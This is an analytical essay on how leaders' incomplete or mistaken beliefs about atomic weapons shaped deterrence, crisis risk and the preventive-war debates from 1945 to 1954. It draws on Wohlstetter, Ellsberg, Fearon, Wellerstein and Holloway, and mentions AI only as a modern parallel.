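# How incomplete understanding of a new technology affects deterrence and crisis risk: nuclear weapons after 1945 and AI today

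## What deterrence requires leaders to know

In November 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened Britain and France with missile attacks that he could not have carried out. When the two countries called off their invasion of Egypt, he concluded that nuclear threats worked, and two years later he tried another, over West Berlin. Most historians instead credit American opposition and financial pressure for ending the invasion, as Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

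Khrushchev misjudged what nuclear weapons could achieve politically. Other early nuclear-age leaders had to guess at more basic things. Harry Truman, for example, approved the bombing of Hiroshima before anyone had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city. Between 1950 and 1962 the American stockpile grew from 369 weapons to more than 27,000, and the Soviet one from a handful to about 3,300. Yet no two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so nobody could check a plan for one against experience. How such ignorance affects the risk of war matters again because armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) and other technologies with which they have little operational experience. *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) raises this concern.

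### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. It therefore depends on what the opponent believes, which is why a U.S. Naval Institute article (1964) treats the enemy's understanding as a requirement alongside the capability to hit back. Jervis (1982), in *Deterrence and Perception*, notes that deterrence can go wrong when the two sides disagree about how much harm the threatened action would do or how likely the threatener is to carry it out.

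Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This capability guards against a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before their owner can use them. He rejected the common view that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Even if the owner dispersed and sheltered the bombers, Wohlstetter put the chance of any one surviving the attack at about one in a million.

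Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have no good reason to use nuclear weapons first or to race for more of them. Zatsepina (2026) still uses the term in this sense in *Waltzing into uncertainty*. Crisis stability, one part of strategic stability, means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, held that such stability exists if neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first. Two states that were both content to wait could still fail that test if either believed the other was motivated to strike.

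Pre-emption means attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack. Preventive war, which is easily confused with pre-emption, means attacking now because one expects the other side to be stronger later, even if it has no plans to attack.

### Five things a leader can be wrong about

A leader may not know something, or may confidently believe something false. The second condition is misperception, and it can concern at least five different things.

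One thing leaders need to know is the weapon's physical effects, including how many people it kills, what it burns, and how far its radioactive debris drifts. These facts are the same for both sides, so both can be ignorant of them in the same way.

A rival knows more about its own forces than anyone else does and usually wants to keep it that way. This secrecy could mislead even able outsiders. In 1956 the physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military analysis, wrote that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. Such warheads were already in development, and Wohlstetter judged that this one secret invalidated Blackett's calculations and much of his optimism about the nuclear balance.

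Leaders also misjudge the reliability of their own systems. Wohlstetter listed six things a retaliatory force must do: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Even informed people got simple facts wrong. The columnist Joseph Alsop counted at least 400 American bomber bases in the NATO countries, more than ten times Wohlstetter's figure. When Wohlstetter's colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, reviewed early claims about missiles and aircraft, they found large errors, almost all of them optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling noted that operators of warning systems may mistake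 an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and that for a given budget, stricter rules against one mistake generally make the other more likely.

A leader can count a rival's weapons correctly and still misread the rival's intentions. When Chinese forces shelled two islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, President Eisenhower was willing to use nuclear weapons to defend them. Holloway thinks Mao Zedong mainly wanted to make a political point and was not trying to seize territory.

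Last, leaders need to know what the rival believes, including what it believes about them. A government with no intention of attacking may face an opponent who is sure that an attack is coming. Such beliefs can have further layers (what they think we think they will do), and they agree at every level only in the special case of common knowledge, where everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

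### When waiting looks more dangerous than striking

A small model shows how these beliefs bear on pre-emption. All its numbers are invented, for illustration only. Let C1 be the cost of a war in which the leader's own side strikes first, C2 the cost of a war in which the rival strikes first, and p the chance that the rival will attack if the leader waits. Striking costs C1 for certain. Waiting costs C2 with probability p and, in the simplest case, nothing otherwise. Striking first therefore looks cheaper whenever

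C1 < p × C2.

If C2 is 100, a leader who believes that a first strike would destroy most of the rival's weapons might put C1 at 30 and would strike once p rose above 0.3. A leader who expects terrible retaliation in any case might put C1 at 90 and would hold back until p passed 0.9. An ambiguous radar report suggesting a 50 per cent chance of attack would lead the first leader to start a war and the second to hold back.

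The model simplifies one in Daniel Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called the threshold the "critical risk" and allowed for losses even in peace. Such losses can weaken deterrence even when no weapon has changed. Suppose the leader who puts C1 at 30 also expects to lose 20 without any war, perhaps because an ally is about to fall. Compared with peace, striking now would add only 10 to the leader's losses, while suffering the rival's first strike would add 80, so the threshold drops from 0.3 to 0.125.

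Overestimating destruction does not always make a leader more cautious in this calculation. If the leader wrongly raises C2 from 100 to 150 and leaves C1 at 30, the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2, because an exaggerated fear of the rival's first strike is a reason to strike before the rival does. If the leader overestimates the power of all bombs alike and doubles both costs, the threshold stays at 0.3. Pre-emption depends mostly on how much worse the leader believes it would be to go second than first, and the number of weapons that would survive affects this more than the damage each one does.

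Ellsberg applied this to the intermediate-range American missiles that planners wanted to put at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, so they would add little to retaliation, but they would add a good deal to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would then have more reason to expect an attack and more to lose by waiting. Submarines, by contrast, could retaliate after a Soviet attack without adding much to an American first strike.

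The chance p is a belief about the other side's thinking, and the other side is making the same estimate. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether small initial fears could grow as each side reacted to the other's fear. Ellsberg expected this to matter most when both critical risks were low. The political scientist Robert Powell later argued that no such spiral arises between rational adversaries, and there is little evidence of one in the record of the 1950s. In Holloway's account, each superpower then had a strong incentive to pre-empt, but neither did. Striking too late was dangerous, but striking early risked starting an unnecessary war. Neither government believed that it could strike first and escape retaliation, which in the model means that both thought C1 was high.

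### How much risk to accept in a crisis

Once both sides have secure second-strike forces, deliberately attacking the other is close to suicide, so threats to do it are hard to believe. Yet nuclear-armed states still put pressure on each other. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, sets out Schelling's explanation: a state can take steps, such as a limited military move, that raise the risk of events slipping out of anyone's control. Each side hopes the other will find the risk too high and back down. Neither has to be reckless to keep going, since each may hate every step and still prefer taking another to giving way.

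A second invented example captures the choice. Let V be the value of what is at stake, W the cost of nuclear war and r the risk of war that comes with standing firm. Standing firm is worthwhile if

r × W < V.

If the stake V is 5, a leader who believes that the destruction from war, W, is 10 can accept a risk of war of up to 0.5, an even chance. A leader who believes that W is 100 can accept only 0.05. In this model, leaders who underestimate destruction will accept more risk, but a false belief can also make them more cautious if it overestimates destruction. Powell uses the term "resolve" for the largest risk that a state will run, which rises with the stake and falls with how destructive a catastrophe would be. Theorists still build on this idea. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models two states that would not launch a nuclear strike over a disputed asset but may fight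 a conventional war that could turn into a nuclear one.

Such a contest starts because the two sides are uncertain about each other's resolve. Powell argues that if both know which of them will run more risk, the less resolute one gives way at the outset, since holding out would only mean giving way later and at greater risk. Crises arise when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute. Suppose two states value the stake at 5 and 3. If both put the loss from war (W) at 10, the highest probability of war they will accept is 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. If both put it at 100, those limits fall to 0.05 and 0.03. The same state gives way in both cases, so a shared mistake about W does not by itself cause a confrontation. But if both sides underestimate W and a confrontation starts for another reason, they will let it go much further.

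Not knowing how bad a war would be may also make leaders more cautious. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that when the odds are very unclear, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates. That habit favours backing down in a dispute over limited stakes, but when an attack seems possible, it could favour launching if the worst outcome a leader imagines is the enemy's missiles arriving first. The effect of ignorance therefore depends on what the leader is unsure of and which decision that uncertainty affects.

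Some of Wohlstetter's contemporaries had argued that uncertainty itself made deterrence safe, because no attacker could be confident of success. Wohlstetter answered that they were confusing their own uncertainty with the enemy's. An American who does not know how accurate Soviet missiles are gains no protection from that, since the Soviet planner may know. An attacker also chooses the time and circumstances of the attack, which removes some of the uncertainty that the defender faces.

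### Why disagreement is worse than shared ignorance

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) described this asymmetry in general terms in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each ($50 less the cost), and both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80 and will accept nothing less, so they can't agree on how to split $100.

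A smaller disagreement can still leave room for a deal. If each state puts its own chance of winning at 60 per cent, each demands $40 and they can settle. The room for a deal disappears only when the two estimates add up to more than 140 per cent.

Ignorance that both sides share works differently. Suppose that one state would really win four times in five, but both believe the odds are even. Both will still accept a fifty-fifty split. Or suppose that both expect even odds but think war would cost them $5 each when the true figure is $20. Each then holds out for at least $45 of the $100 at stake instead of $30, so the range of acceptable deals shrinks from $40 wide to $10. Shared ignorance of a weapon's destructiveness therefore leaves less margin for other mistakes, but war follows only if some further disagreement uses up that margin.

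Fearon adopts the standard assumption that two fully rational people with the same information will reach the same estimate. Rational leaders must therefore disagree because one side has private information that the other lacks. Both could avoid a destructive war by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength or determination to get a better bargain, or hide its strength because a plan loses its value once the enemy knows it.

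Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved, and Fearon finds that Russian confidence was a major reason why the Tsar's government refused to compromise. Japan could not correct the mistake, because Russia would not have believed mere assurances and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. In 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. A government can make its warnings more credible by doing something a bluffer would be less likely to do, such as mobilising troops, but such actions often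 raise the risk of war.

In a 1959 lecture that RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), Daniel Ellsberg observed that a threat works through the victim's subjective estimates of costs and risks. A state making a nuclear threat may try to shift those estimates by making it impossible for itself to back down, or by appearing irrational.

Fearon also notes that military analysts with the same information may disagree about how a technology, doctrine or tactic will perform in battle, because the world is complicated. He classes this as bounded rationality, the limited ability of real people to work through a hard problem, and so leaves it out of a theory of fully rational states. This exclusion matters a great deal for a new weapon because there is no past war to settle the question. Two competent general staffs could study the same test results and disagree in good faith,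 and sharing secrets would not resolve their disagreement.

Ignorance is not the only cause of war. Fearon shows that a declining state may rationally launch a preventive war even when both sides agree about everything, because the rising state cannot commit to being moderate once it is strong. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient. States that hide information from each other usually stay at peace, and Gartzke considers it nearly a matter of chance which particular disputes end in war. Showing that leaders held false beliefs in a crisis therefore does not show that those beliefs made the crisis dangerous.

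## 1945–1949: What leaders believed the atomic bomb could do

Harry Truman became president in April 1945 without knowing that his government was building an atomic bomb. His first full briefing on it, on 25 April, lasted at most 45 minutes. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, brought a 23-page report covering subjects from the nature of the weapon to the plans for using it. Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained about having to read papers. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), argues that Truman never properly caught up, and that he believed Hiroshima was a military base, not a city, when he let the bombing go ahead.

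### Truman and Hiroshima

The people who chose the targets knew the bomb would destroy more than a military target. Early discussions in Washington had assumed a military target. The historian Sean Malloy, in *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'*, traces the switch to cities to technical worries at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, about delivering the weapon and making it work. In May 1945 a committee of officers and scientists agreed that any small military objective should sit inside a much larger area open to blast damage, in case the bomb missed. Later that month Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, chaired a meeting where those present preferred to target a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses, according to the minutes that Burr (2005) published in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*.

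Kyoto, Japan's former capital, was at the top of the target list until Stimson set out to save it. He last raised the matter with Truman on 24 July, during the Allied conference at Potsdam in Germany. According to Stimson's diary, they agreed that bombing the city would be a wanton act that might embitter the Japanese for years and turn them towards the Soviet Union. Truman gave a different account in his journal the next day, writing that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at military objectives and servicemen, "not women and children", and describing the target as "a purely military one". Wellerstein thinks that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between civilian Kyoto and military Hiroshima, and that Truman believed him.

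Drafts of Truman's radio address on the evening of 9 August offer further evidence. Five survive in the papers of his speechwriter, Samuel Rosenman, and Wellerstein (2018) compares them in *A “purely military” target?*. Truman began writing on the ship home from Potsdam. The first draft mentions the bomb only in passing, and someone has written "Why we dropped bomb on Hiroshima" by hand under that passage. The second draft calls Hiroshima "purely a military base" and explains that the United States had not wanted to destroy the lives of women, children and innocent civilians in this first attack, wording very close to that of Truman's journal. "Purely a military base" remained through the fifth draft. In the speech he delivered, Truman dropped "purely" and claimed only to have avoided killing civilians "insofar as possible".

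In the meantime, on the morning of 8 August, Stimson had shown Truman an aerial photograph of the damage to Hiroshima. American newspapers soon reported that the bomb had destroyed 60 per cent of the city. One put the dead at 200,000, which was too high because it assumed that 60 per cent of the population had died.

On 10 August, the day after a second bomb destroyed Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third would be ready within about a week. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote on the report that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, noted in his diary that Truman thought wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids".

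Nagasaki may have surprised Truman as well. The schedule Stimson showed him on 24 July listed one bomb "of tested type" for about 6 August and a second for about 24 August. It covered only the plutonium design, which the army had just tested in New Mexico, so it left out the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. Wellerstein thinks it unclear whether Truman understood that two bombs would be dropped in quick succession.

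Wellerstein calls his case "highly interpretive" and acknowledges that most scholars read the journal entry differently. The interpretation depends heavily on how one fills gaps in the record. According to the introduction to *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, an online copy of the strike order, Truman approved the order at Potsdam. But Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had found no evidence from the time that Truman even saw it.

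There are other ways to read the documents. Once newspapers were describing a ruined city, any speechwriter would have cut "purely", whatever Truman had believed the week before. Wellerstein also suggests that Truman, who did not normally keep a diary, may have written the Potsdam journal as raw material for later statements. If so, the match between journal and speech could reflect the story he wanted to tell as much as what he believed. And Stimson had reported his committee's recommendations to Truman on 6 June, so Truman may have heard about the workers' houses. But the Publishers Weekly review of Wellerstein's book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, points out that Stimson's notes of his briefings never show him telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement prepared for Truman gave the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". The order of 10 August is also easier to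 explain if Truman had just learned something that shocked him.

Reviewers have mostly welcomed the book. Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026), calls the argument about Hiroshima its most original and most provocative. Lauder, a former CIA official, writes in *The Burden of the Bomb* that the case is strong. The book also won the 2026 Harry S. Truman Book Award, and the Truman Library Institute (2026) called its interpretation "bold and arresting" when announcing the prize. The reviewers' reservations are about other parts of the book. Ross finds the years from 1945 to 1950 treated more briskly than the rest, and Lauder regrets the absence of a classic article on the hydrogen bomb decision. Neither considers whether a rival reading would fit the documents, so their praise does not settle whether Wellerstein is right.

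Historians had already disagreed about how much Truman decided. Burr recounts that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argued that he made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare, while Barton Bernstein found that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. The National Security Archive (2017), a research organisation that publishes declassified records, likewise concludes that Truman later claimed more responsibility than the record supports. Wellerstein gives an account that resembles Bernstein's, but adds that Truman misunderstood the plan he left unchanged.

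If Wellerstein is right, Truman's mistake at first removed a reason to object to the attack. He might still have let it go ahead had he known better, since American bombers had been burning Japanese cities for months. Discovering the mistake seems to have made him more cautious. In July 1948 he told a group of advisers and generals that the bomb "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people", and he resisted military demands for custody of the weapons. The summary of Wellerstein's book presents Truman's decision and misunderstanding as the major reason nobody has used an atomic bomb since 1945. That seems too much to attribute to one man's shock, especially as later presidents had their own reasons for restraint.

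### What officials knew about radiation

Truman also did not know that the bomb would keep killing people for weeks after it exploded. As early as March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had warned the British government that wind might carry radioactive material several miles and kill people there, and that some victims would fall ill only after a delay. They thought these effects might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use.

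In *A Very Pleasant Way to Die* (2012), Malloy concludes that Manhattan Project scientists had documented most of the serious radiation injuries that Japanese doctors would later see. From 1942 the project's Chicago laboratory needed to know how much radiation its workers could safely take, so its doctors exposed animals and human subjects to measured doses. People showed symptoms and altered blood counts at doses between 20 and 100 roentgens, the unit then in use. Animals developed tumours and fatal bleeding.

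Officials considered using radiation itself as a weapon. In 1943, a committee studied the possible use of a reactor's radioactive products against an enemy, and its members repeatedly compared this to poison gas. Groves wrote that he did not believe the United States would start such warfare. Malloy found no evidence that anyone told President Roosevelt or Stimson about the research.

The Chicago findings also did not reach the people planning the attack on Japan. Groves restricted communication between the laboratories, partly for security and partly to keep scientists focused on their own tasks. The physicists at Los Alamos were under great pressure to make the bomb explode, and many physical scientists still believed that the body could recover fully from radiation. The air force could also describe blast in familiar terms, such as gutted factories and destroyed homes, but had no such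 terms for radiation sickness.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told the targeting committee in May 1945 that the bomb's initial radiation would kill people within about six-tenths of a mile and injure them within a mile, but his recommendations dealt only with the safety of American aircrews and occupation troops. On 31 May he told Stimson's committee that neutrons would endanger life for at least two-thirds of a mile, and nobody there seems to have pursued the point. Stimson did not mention it to Truman. Norman Ramsey, a physicist on the project, later described the common assumption that a flying brick would already have killed anyone close enough to be harmed by radiation.

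On 17 August, eleven days after the bombing, the Hiroshima doctor Michihiko Hachiya saw that many of his patients were losing their hair and bleeding under the skin. Some had arrived with minor injuries and seemed to be recovering, but then died. When such reports reached the American press, Groves telephoned an army surgeon who had no expertise in radiation and asked him to confirm that they were "a good dose of propaganda". The surgeon agreed and blamed ordinary burns. Groves had also sent survey teams to Japan, and they confirmed the delayed deaths. He could no longer deny them when he testified to a Senate committee in November 1945, so he said that there had been few such casualties and that doctors called death from radiation "a very pleasant way to die".

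Historians and journalists disagree about how honest Groves was. A journalist's account republished by Bunk (2023) says he moved from ignorance to denial and then to wilful deception. Wellerstein (2012), in *Who knew about radiation sickness, and when?*, calls his conduct spin, not a cover-up. Japan was putting out false stories, including one that it had its own atomic bombs. Other reports wrongly claimed that nobody could live in Hiroshima for generations. Groves was therefore ready to disbelieve the true reports too.

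Malloy thinks an informed discussion of radiation might at least have changed how American leaders debated using the bomb, because they considered poison weapons a separate and less acceptable category. Wellerstein doubts it would have changed the decision. Later estimates attributed 15 to 20 per cent of the deaths to radiation, but nobody could have offered a convincing figure beforehand. He also does not believe that leaders prepared to destroy a city would have stopped because of a somewhat higher death toll.

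Ignorance more clearly encouraged boldness in the plans for battlefield use. Groves advised Marshall that American soldiers could move through an area after an atomic attack. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, had set out conditions for doing so safely, including precautions against radioactive debris, but Groves left them out. Wellerstein believes that following this advice would have killed American soldiers, though he acknowledges that a bomb exploding high in the air may leave little contamination on the ground. Because Japan surrendered, no one acted on the advice.

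### Stalin's response to the American monopoly

American officials also expected too much of the bomb in diplomacy. In May 1945 Stimson compared the country's position towards Moscow to a "royal straight flush" and thought the bomb would be the "master card". Holloway judges that Truman used it mainly to force Japan to surrender but also believed it would help him deal with the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin. Stalin saw the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union. Two weeks after Hiroshima he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

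When the Allied foreign ministers met in London that September to discuss the postwar settlement, the Americans hoped the Soviet Union would be more accommodating, but it was more stubborn. Stalin feared that concessions would look like weakness and bring further demands. He called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". The more the bomb worried him, the more reason he had to hide that worry. This fits the problem Fearon described, in which a state hides its weakness to get a better bargain.

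Stalin was partly right about American intentions, as Stimson's card metaphors suggest, although Truman made no explicit nuclear threat against him. Holloway finds that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious and less willing to compromise. Stalin avoided war but would not give way in negotiations, and relations became more tense than they would otherwise have been. Even so, few people in the late 1940s expected another world war soon, and all the wartime allies reduced their forces. The American misjudgement made a settlement harder to reach, but there is little sign that it brought war closer.

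In 1948 Truman tried to take advantage of what the Soviet Union did not know about American nuclear forces. After the Soviets closed the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, he sent B-29 bombers to Europe in July. A B-29 had dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, and he meant the deployment as a hint that an attack on Western Europe could bring a nuclear response. But these aircraft lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. That same month, Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not a weapon for military use.

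If Stalin believed the bombers could carry atomic bombs, his mistake gave him a reason for caution. If he knew they could not, he could still see their deployment as a commitment, because the Americans had other aircraft that could carry atomic weapons. The bluff was safer than Khrushchev's in 1956 because the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Holloway explains the deployment's purpose but does not say it had any particular effect on Stalin, so the deployment is weak evidence that Soviet uncertainty kept the peace.

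### Planning for a long war

Military planners on both sides expected less of the bomb than politicians did. In September 1948 Truman endorsed a policy paper that said the United States must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and effectively, and an atomic air offensive became the centre of American strategy for a war with the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, had asked a committee what such an offensive would achieve. In May 1949 the committee concluded that dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not be enough to defeat the Soviet Union.

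The Joint Chiefs built this conclusion into an emergency war plan called Offtackle, which they approved that December. They assumed that Soviet armies would attack in Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East and that bombing would not stop them. The Western allies would lose most of Western Europe but try to hold Britain and North Africa. They would then bomb the Soviet Union, build up forces in Britain and fight their way back into Europe, much as they had between 1942 and 1945. Holloway infers from surviving fragments of Soviet planning that Soviet planners in 1950 pictured nearly the same war, in which American atomic bombing failed to defeat the Soviet Union while Soviet armies pushed the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East.

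Given how few bombs existed, the planners may have been right, but they probably underestimated what each bomb would do. Malloy draws on the political scientist Lynn Eden, who found that American planners during the Cold War routinely left out fire damage, even though it was extensive and predictable. They kept using methods from the Second World War that measured blast.

This underestimate could encourage restraint. In 1949 only the United States could carry out an atomic attack, so American planners who left out fire underestimated only the damage to the enemy. A surprise attack on the Soviet Union therefore looked less decisive than it might have been. In the earlier model, the expected cost of starting a war (C1) stayed high because even a successful air offensive would leave years of fighting ahead. The two sides also broadly agreed about how such a war would go, which left less room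 for the rival overconfidence that Fearon considers dangerous. Ignoring fire would have a different effect once the Soviet Union could bomb American cities, because planners would then be underestimating their own country's losses too.

### How long the monopoly would last

American leaders were warned early that other countries would get the bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior science administrators overseeing the project, wrote to Stimson about the limits of secrecy and the danger of an arms race. Two historians whom Burr cites think Bush and Conant wanted to correct Roosevelt's casual belief that America and Britain could keep the bomb to themselves after the war. Stimson told Truman at the April 1945 briefing that the United States could not remain the only country with the bomb indefinitely.

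Officials found it much harder to predict when the monopoly would end. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, which by Holloway's account was several years before the date the CIA considered probable. The Soviet government had been too optimistic. In 1946 it had set a target date of around the start of 1948, twenty months before the test took place.

The American error probably made the government bolder in its commitments. Holloway finds that the bomb gave American leaders the confidence to promise to defend other countries, above all in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. An official who trusted the CIA's estimate could expect the Soviet Union to be unable to answer an atomic attack in kind for several more years, but that period ended less than five months after the treaty was signed. A correct forecast might not have stopped the treaty, though, because leaders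 also signed it out of fear of Soviet power in Europe.

The same error weakened the case for preventive war, because anyone tempted to attack the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons appeared to have several years to decide. The Soviet test in August 1949 ended that argument for waiting, although it did not give Stalin a usable arsenal. Soviet factories had enough plutonium for a second bomb only on 1 November and for a third on 28 December.

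## 1949–1954: Preventive war and the use of the bomb in Korea

Once the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, the American lead was bound to shrink, and some Americans argued for going to war while it lasted. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said at the Boston Navy Yard that the country should accept "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that senior officers had made similar arguments for years.

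### The arithmetic of attacking early

Preventive war can be set out in a simple calculation, again with invented numbers. Let everything in dispute between two states be worth 1. A state that fights now wins it all with probability p (here the chance of victory, not the chance of being attacked) and bears a cost c whoever wins, so war is worth p − c. If the state waits until its rival has caught up, it expects to end up with a share s. Attacking looks better when

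p − c > s.

Suppose p is 0.8 and s is 0.5, so waiting is worth 0.5. If the leader thinks war would cost 0.2, fighting is worth 0.6 and is better than waiting. If the leader thinks it would cost 0.5, fighting is worth only 0.3 and waiting is better. The two choices are equal at a cost of 0.3, so two advisers who disagree only about the cost can give opposite advice.

The share s also depends on a forecast, because waiting might lead to a lasting peace or to a later war against a stronger enemy. Suppose peace would leave the state with 0.5, the later war would be worth −0.5, and the chance of that war is q. Then s = 0.5 × (1 − q) − 0.5 × q = 0.5 − q. An adviser who puts the cost of war now at 0.5 would wait if q was below 0.2 and attack if it was higher. An adviser certain that war was coming would attack at almost any cost.

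Nobody in 1950 could estimate these numbers with confidence. The chance of victory depended on what atomic bombing would do to the Soviet Union. The committee that had studied an attack on seventy Soviet cities expected it to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but thought it might also unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. Yet Japan had surrendered within days of the atomic bombing of two of its cities. American planners had considered aiming at civilian morale in 1948. Gentile finds that they drew back because they wanted to understand better whether killing civilians would break a country's will.

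The harm from a war depended partly on how many bombs the Soviet Union could deliver in return. *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950, cited American intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. It admitted that these figures rested on incomplete coverage of Soviet activities. It also had no proper estimate of Soviet bombing accuracy, and suggested assuming that 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs would reach their targets. The estimate for mid-1950 may have been too high. At their late-1949 rate of production, Soviet factories would have had enough plutonium for about six bombs by then, although production may have sped up.

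The value of waiting was even harder to judge, because it depended on what Soviet leaders would do several years later with an arsenal they did not yet have.

### The advocates of preventive war

The military case for preventive war began with the belief that most attacking bombers would get through, so the only protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories first. General Orvil Anderson taught this at the Air War College, which he ran from 1947. In an official report on the air war against Japan, he had already argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force would be defence. By this argument, the United States would not have to show that an attack was coming soon. When Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the air force chief of staff removed him from his post.

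A similar proposal reached the White House in December 1947. The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Island had concluded that the United States should redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the proposal. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs and noted that the decision was political. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, explained that the proposed law would require the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

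Gentile uses "preventive war" broadly, and some of his evidence fits pre-emption better. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, for example, hinted at a surprise attack with biological weapons if there was evidence that the Soviet Union meant to use its own. But in the same memorandum he argued for a largely nuclear preventive war.

Some civilians also advocated preventive war or the threat of it. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), which Blackwell reviews in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, lists Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Leo Szilard among them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and would have been prepared to carry out the threat. He reasoned that a war in which only one side had nuclear weapons would be less terrible than a later one in which both did. In terms of the calculation above,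 Russell thought q was high and the later war's value very low.

Quester doubted that a preventive war would have solved the problem permanently. If other countries could still build bombs after a Soviet defeat, the victor would not keep the full prize of 1, so the calculation would overstate the gain from an attack.

### NSC 68 and the danger of 1954

Truman had asked for a study of what the Soviet test meant. Paul Nitze, head of policy planning at the State Department, led the team that wrote the study, *NSC 68*, between February and April 1950. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that by then Nitze thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn.

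The team expected the danger to peak in 1954. With 200 bombs, the Soviet Union could deliver about 100 on American targets and seriously damage the country. *NSC 68* treats a Soviet surprise attack as a real possibility from that point, because Soviet leaders might think they could wipe out American atomic superiority in one blow. Two large arsenals might then be "an incitement to war" instead of a deterrent. This reasoning is close to Wohlstetter's later argument that deterrence depends on which weapons would survive an attack. But the team had little evidence about whether Soviet leaders would take such a risk.

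Nitze's team rejected preventive war, even though this forecast gave anyone who believed it a reason to attack before 1954. Like the Joint Chiefs, they expected a long war even after atomic bombing, and they thought many of the people the United States wanted to protect would die in it. They also wrote that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". The team did allow for pre-emption, recommending that if a Soviet attack was already on its way, the United States strike before it landed, if possible.

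They proposed instead to postpone the dangerous date by quickly building up American and allied forces. They had a bureaucratic reason to describe the danger starkly. According to *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. The 1954 date is therefore better evidence of what Acheson and Nitze wanted others to fear than of what they firmly expected, though Nitze seems to have been sincerely alarmed.

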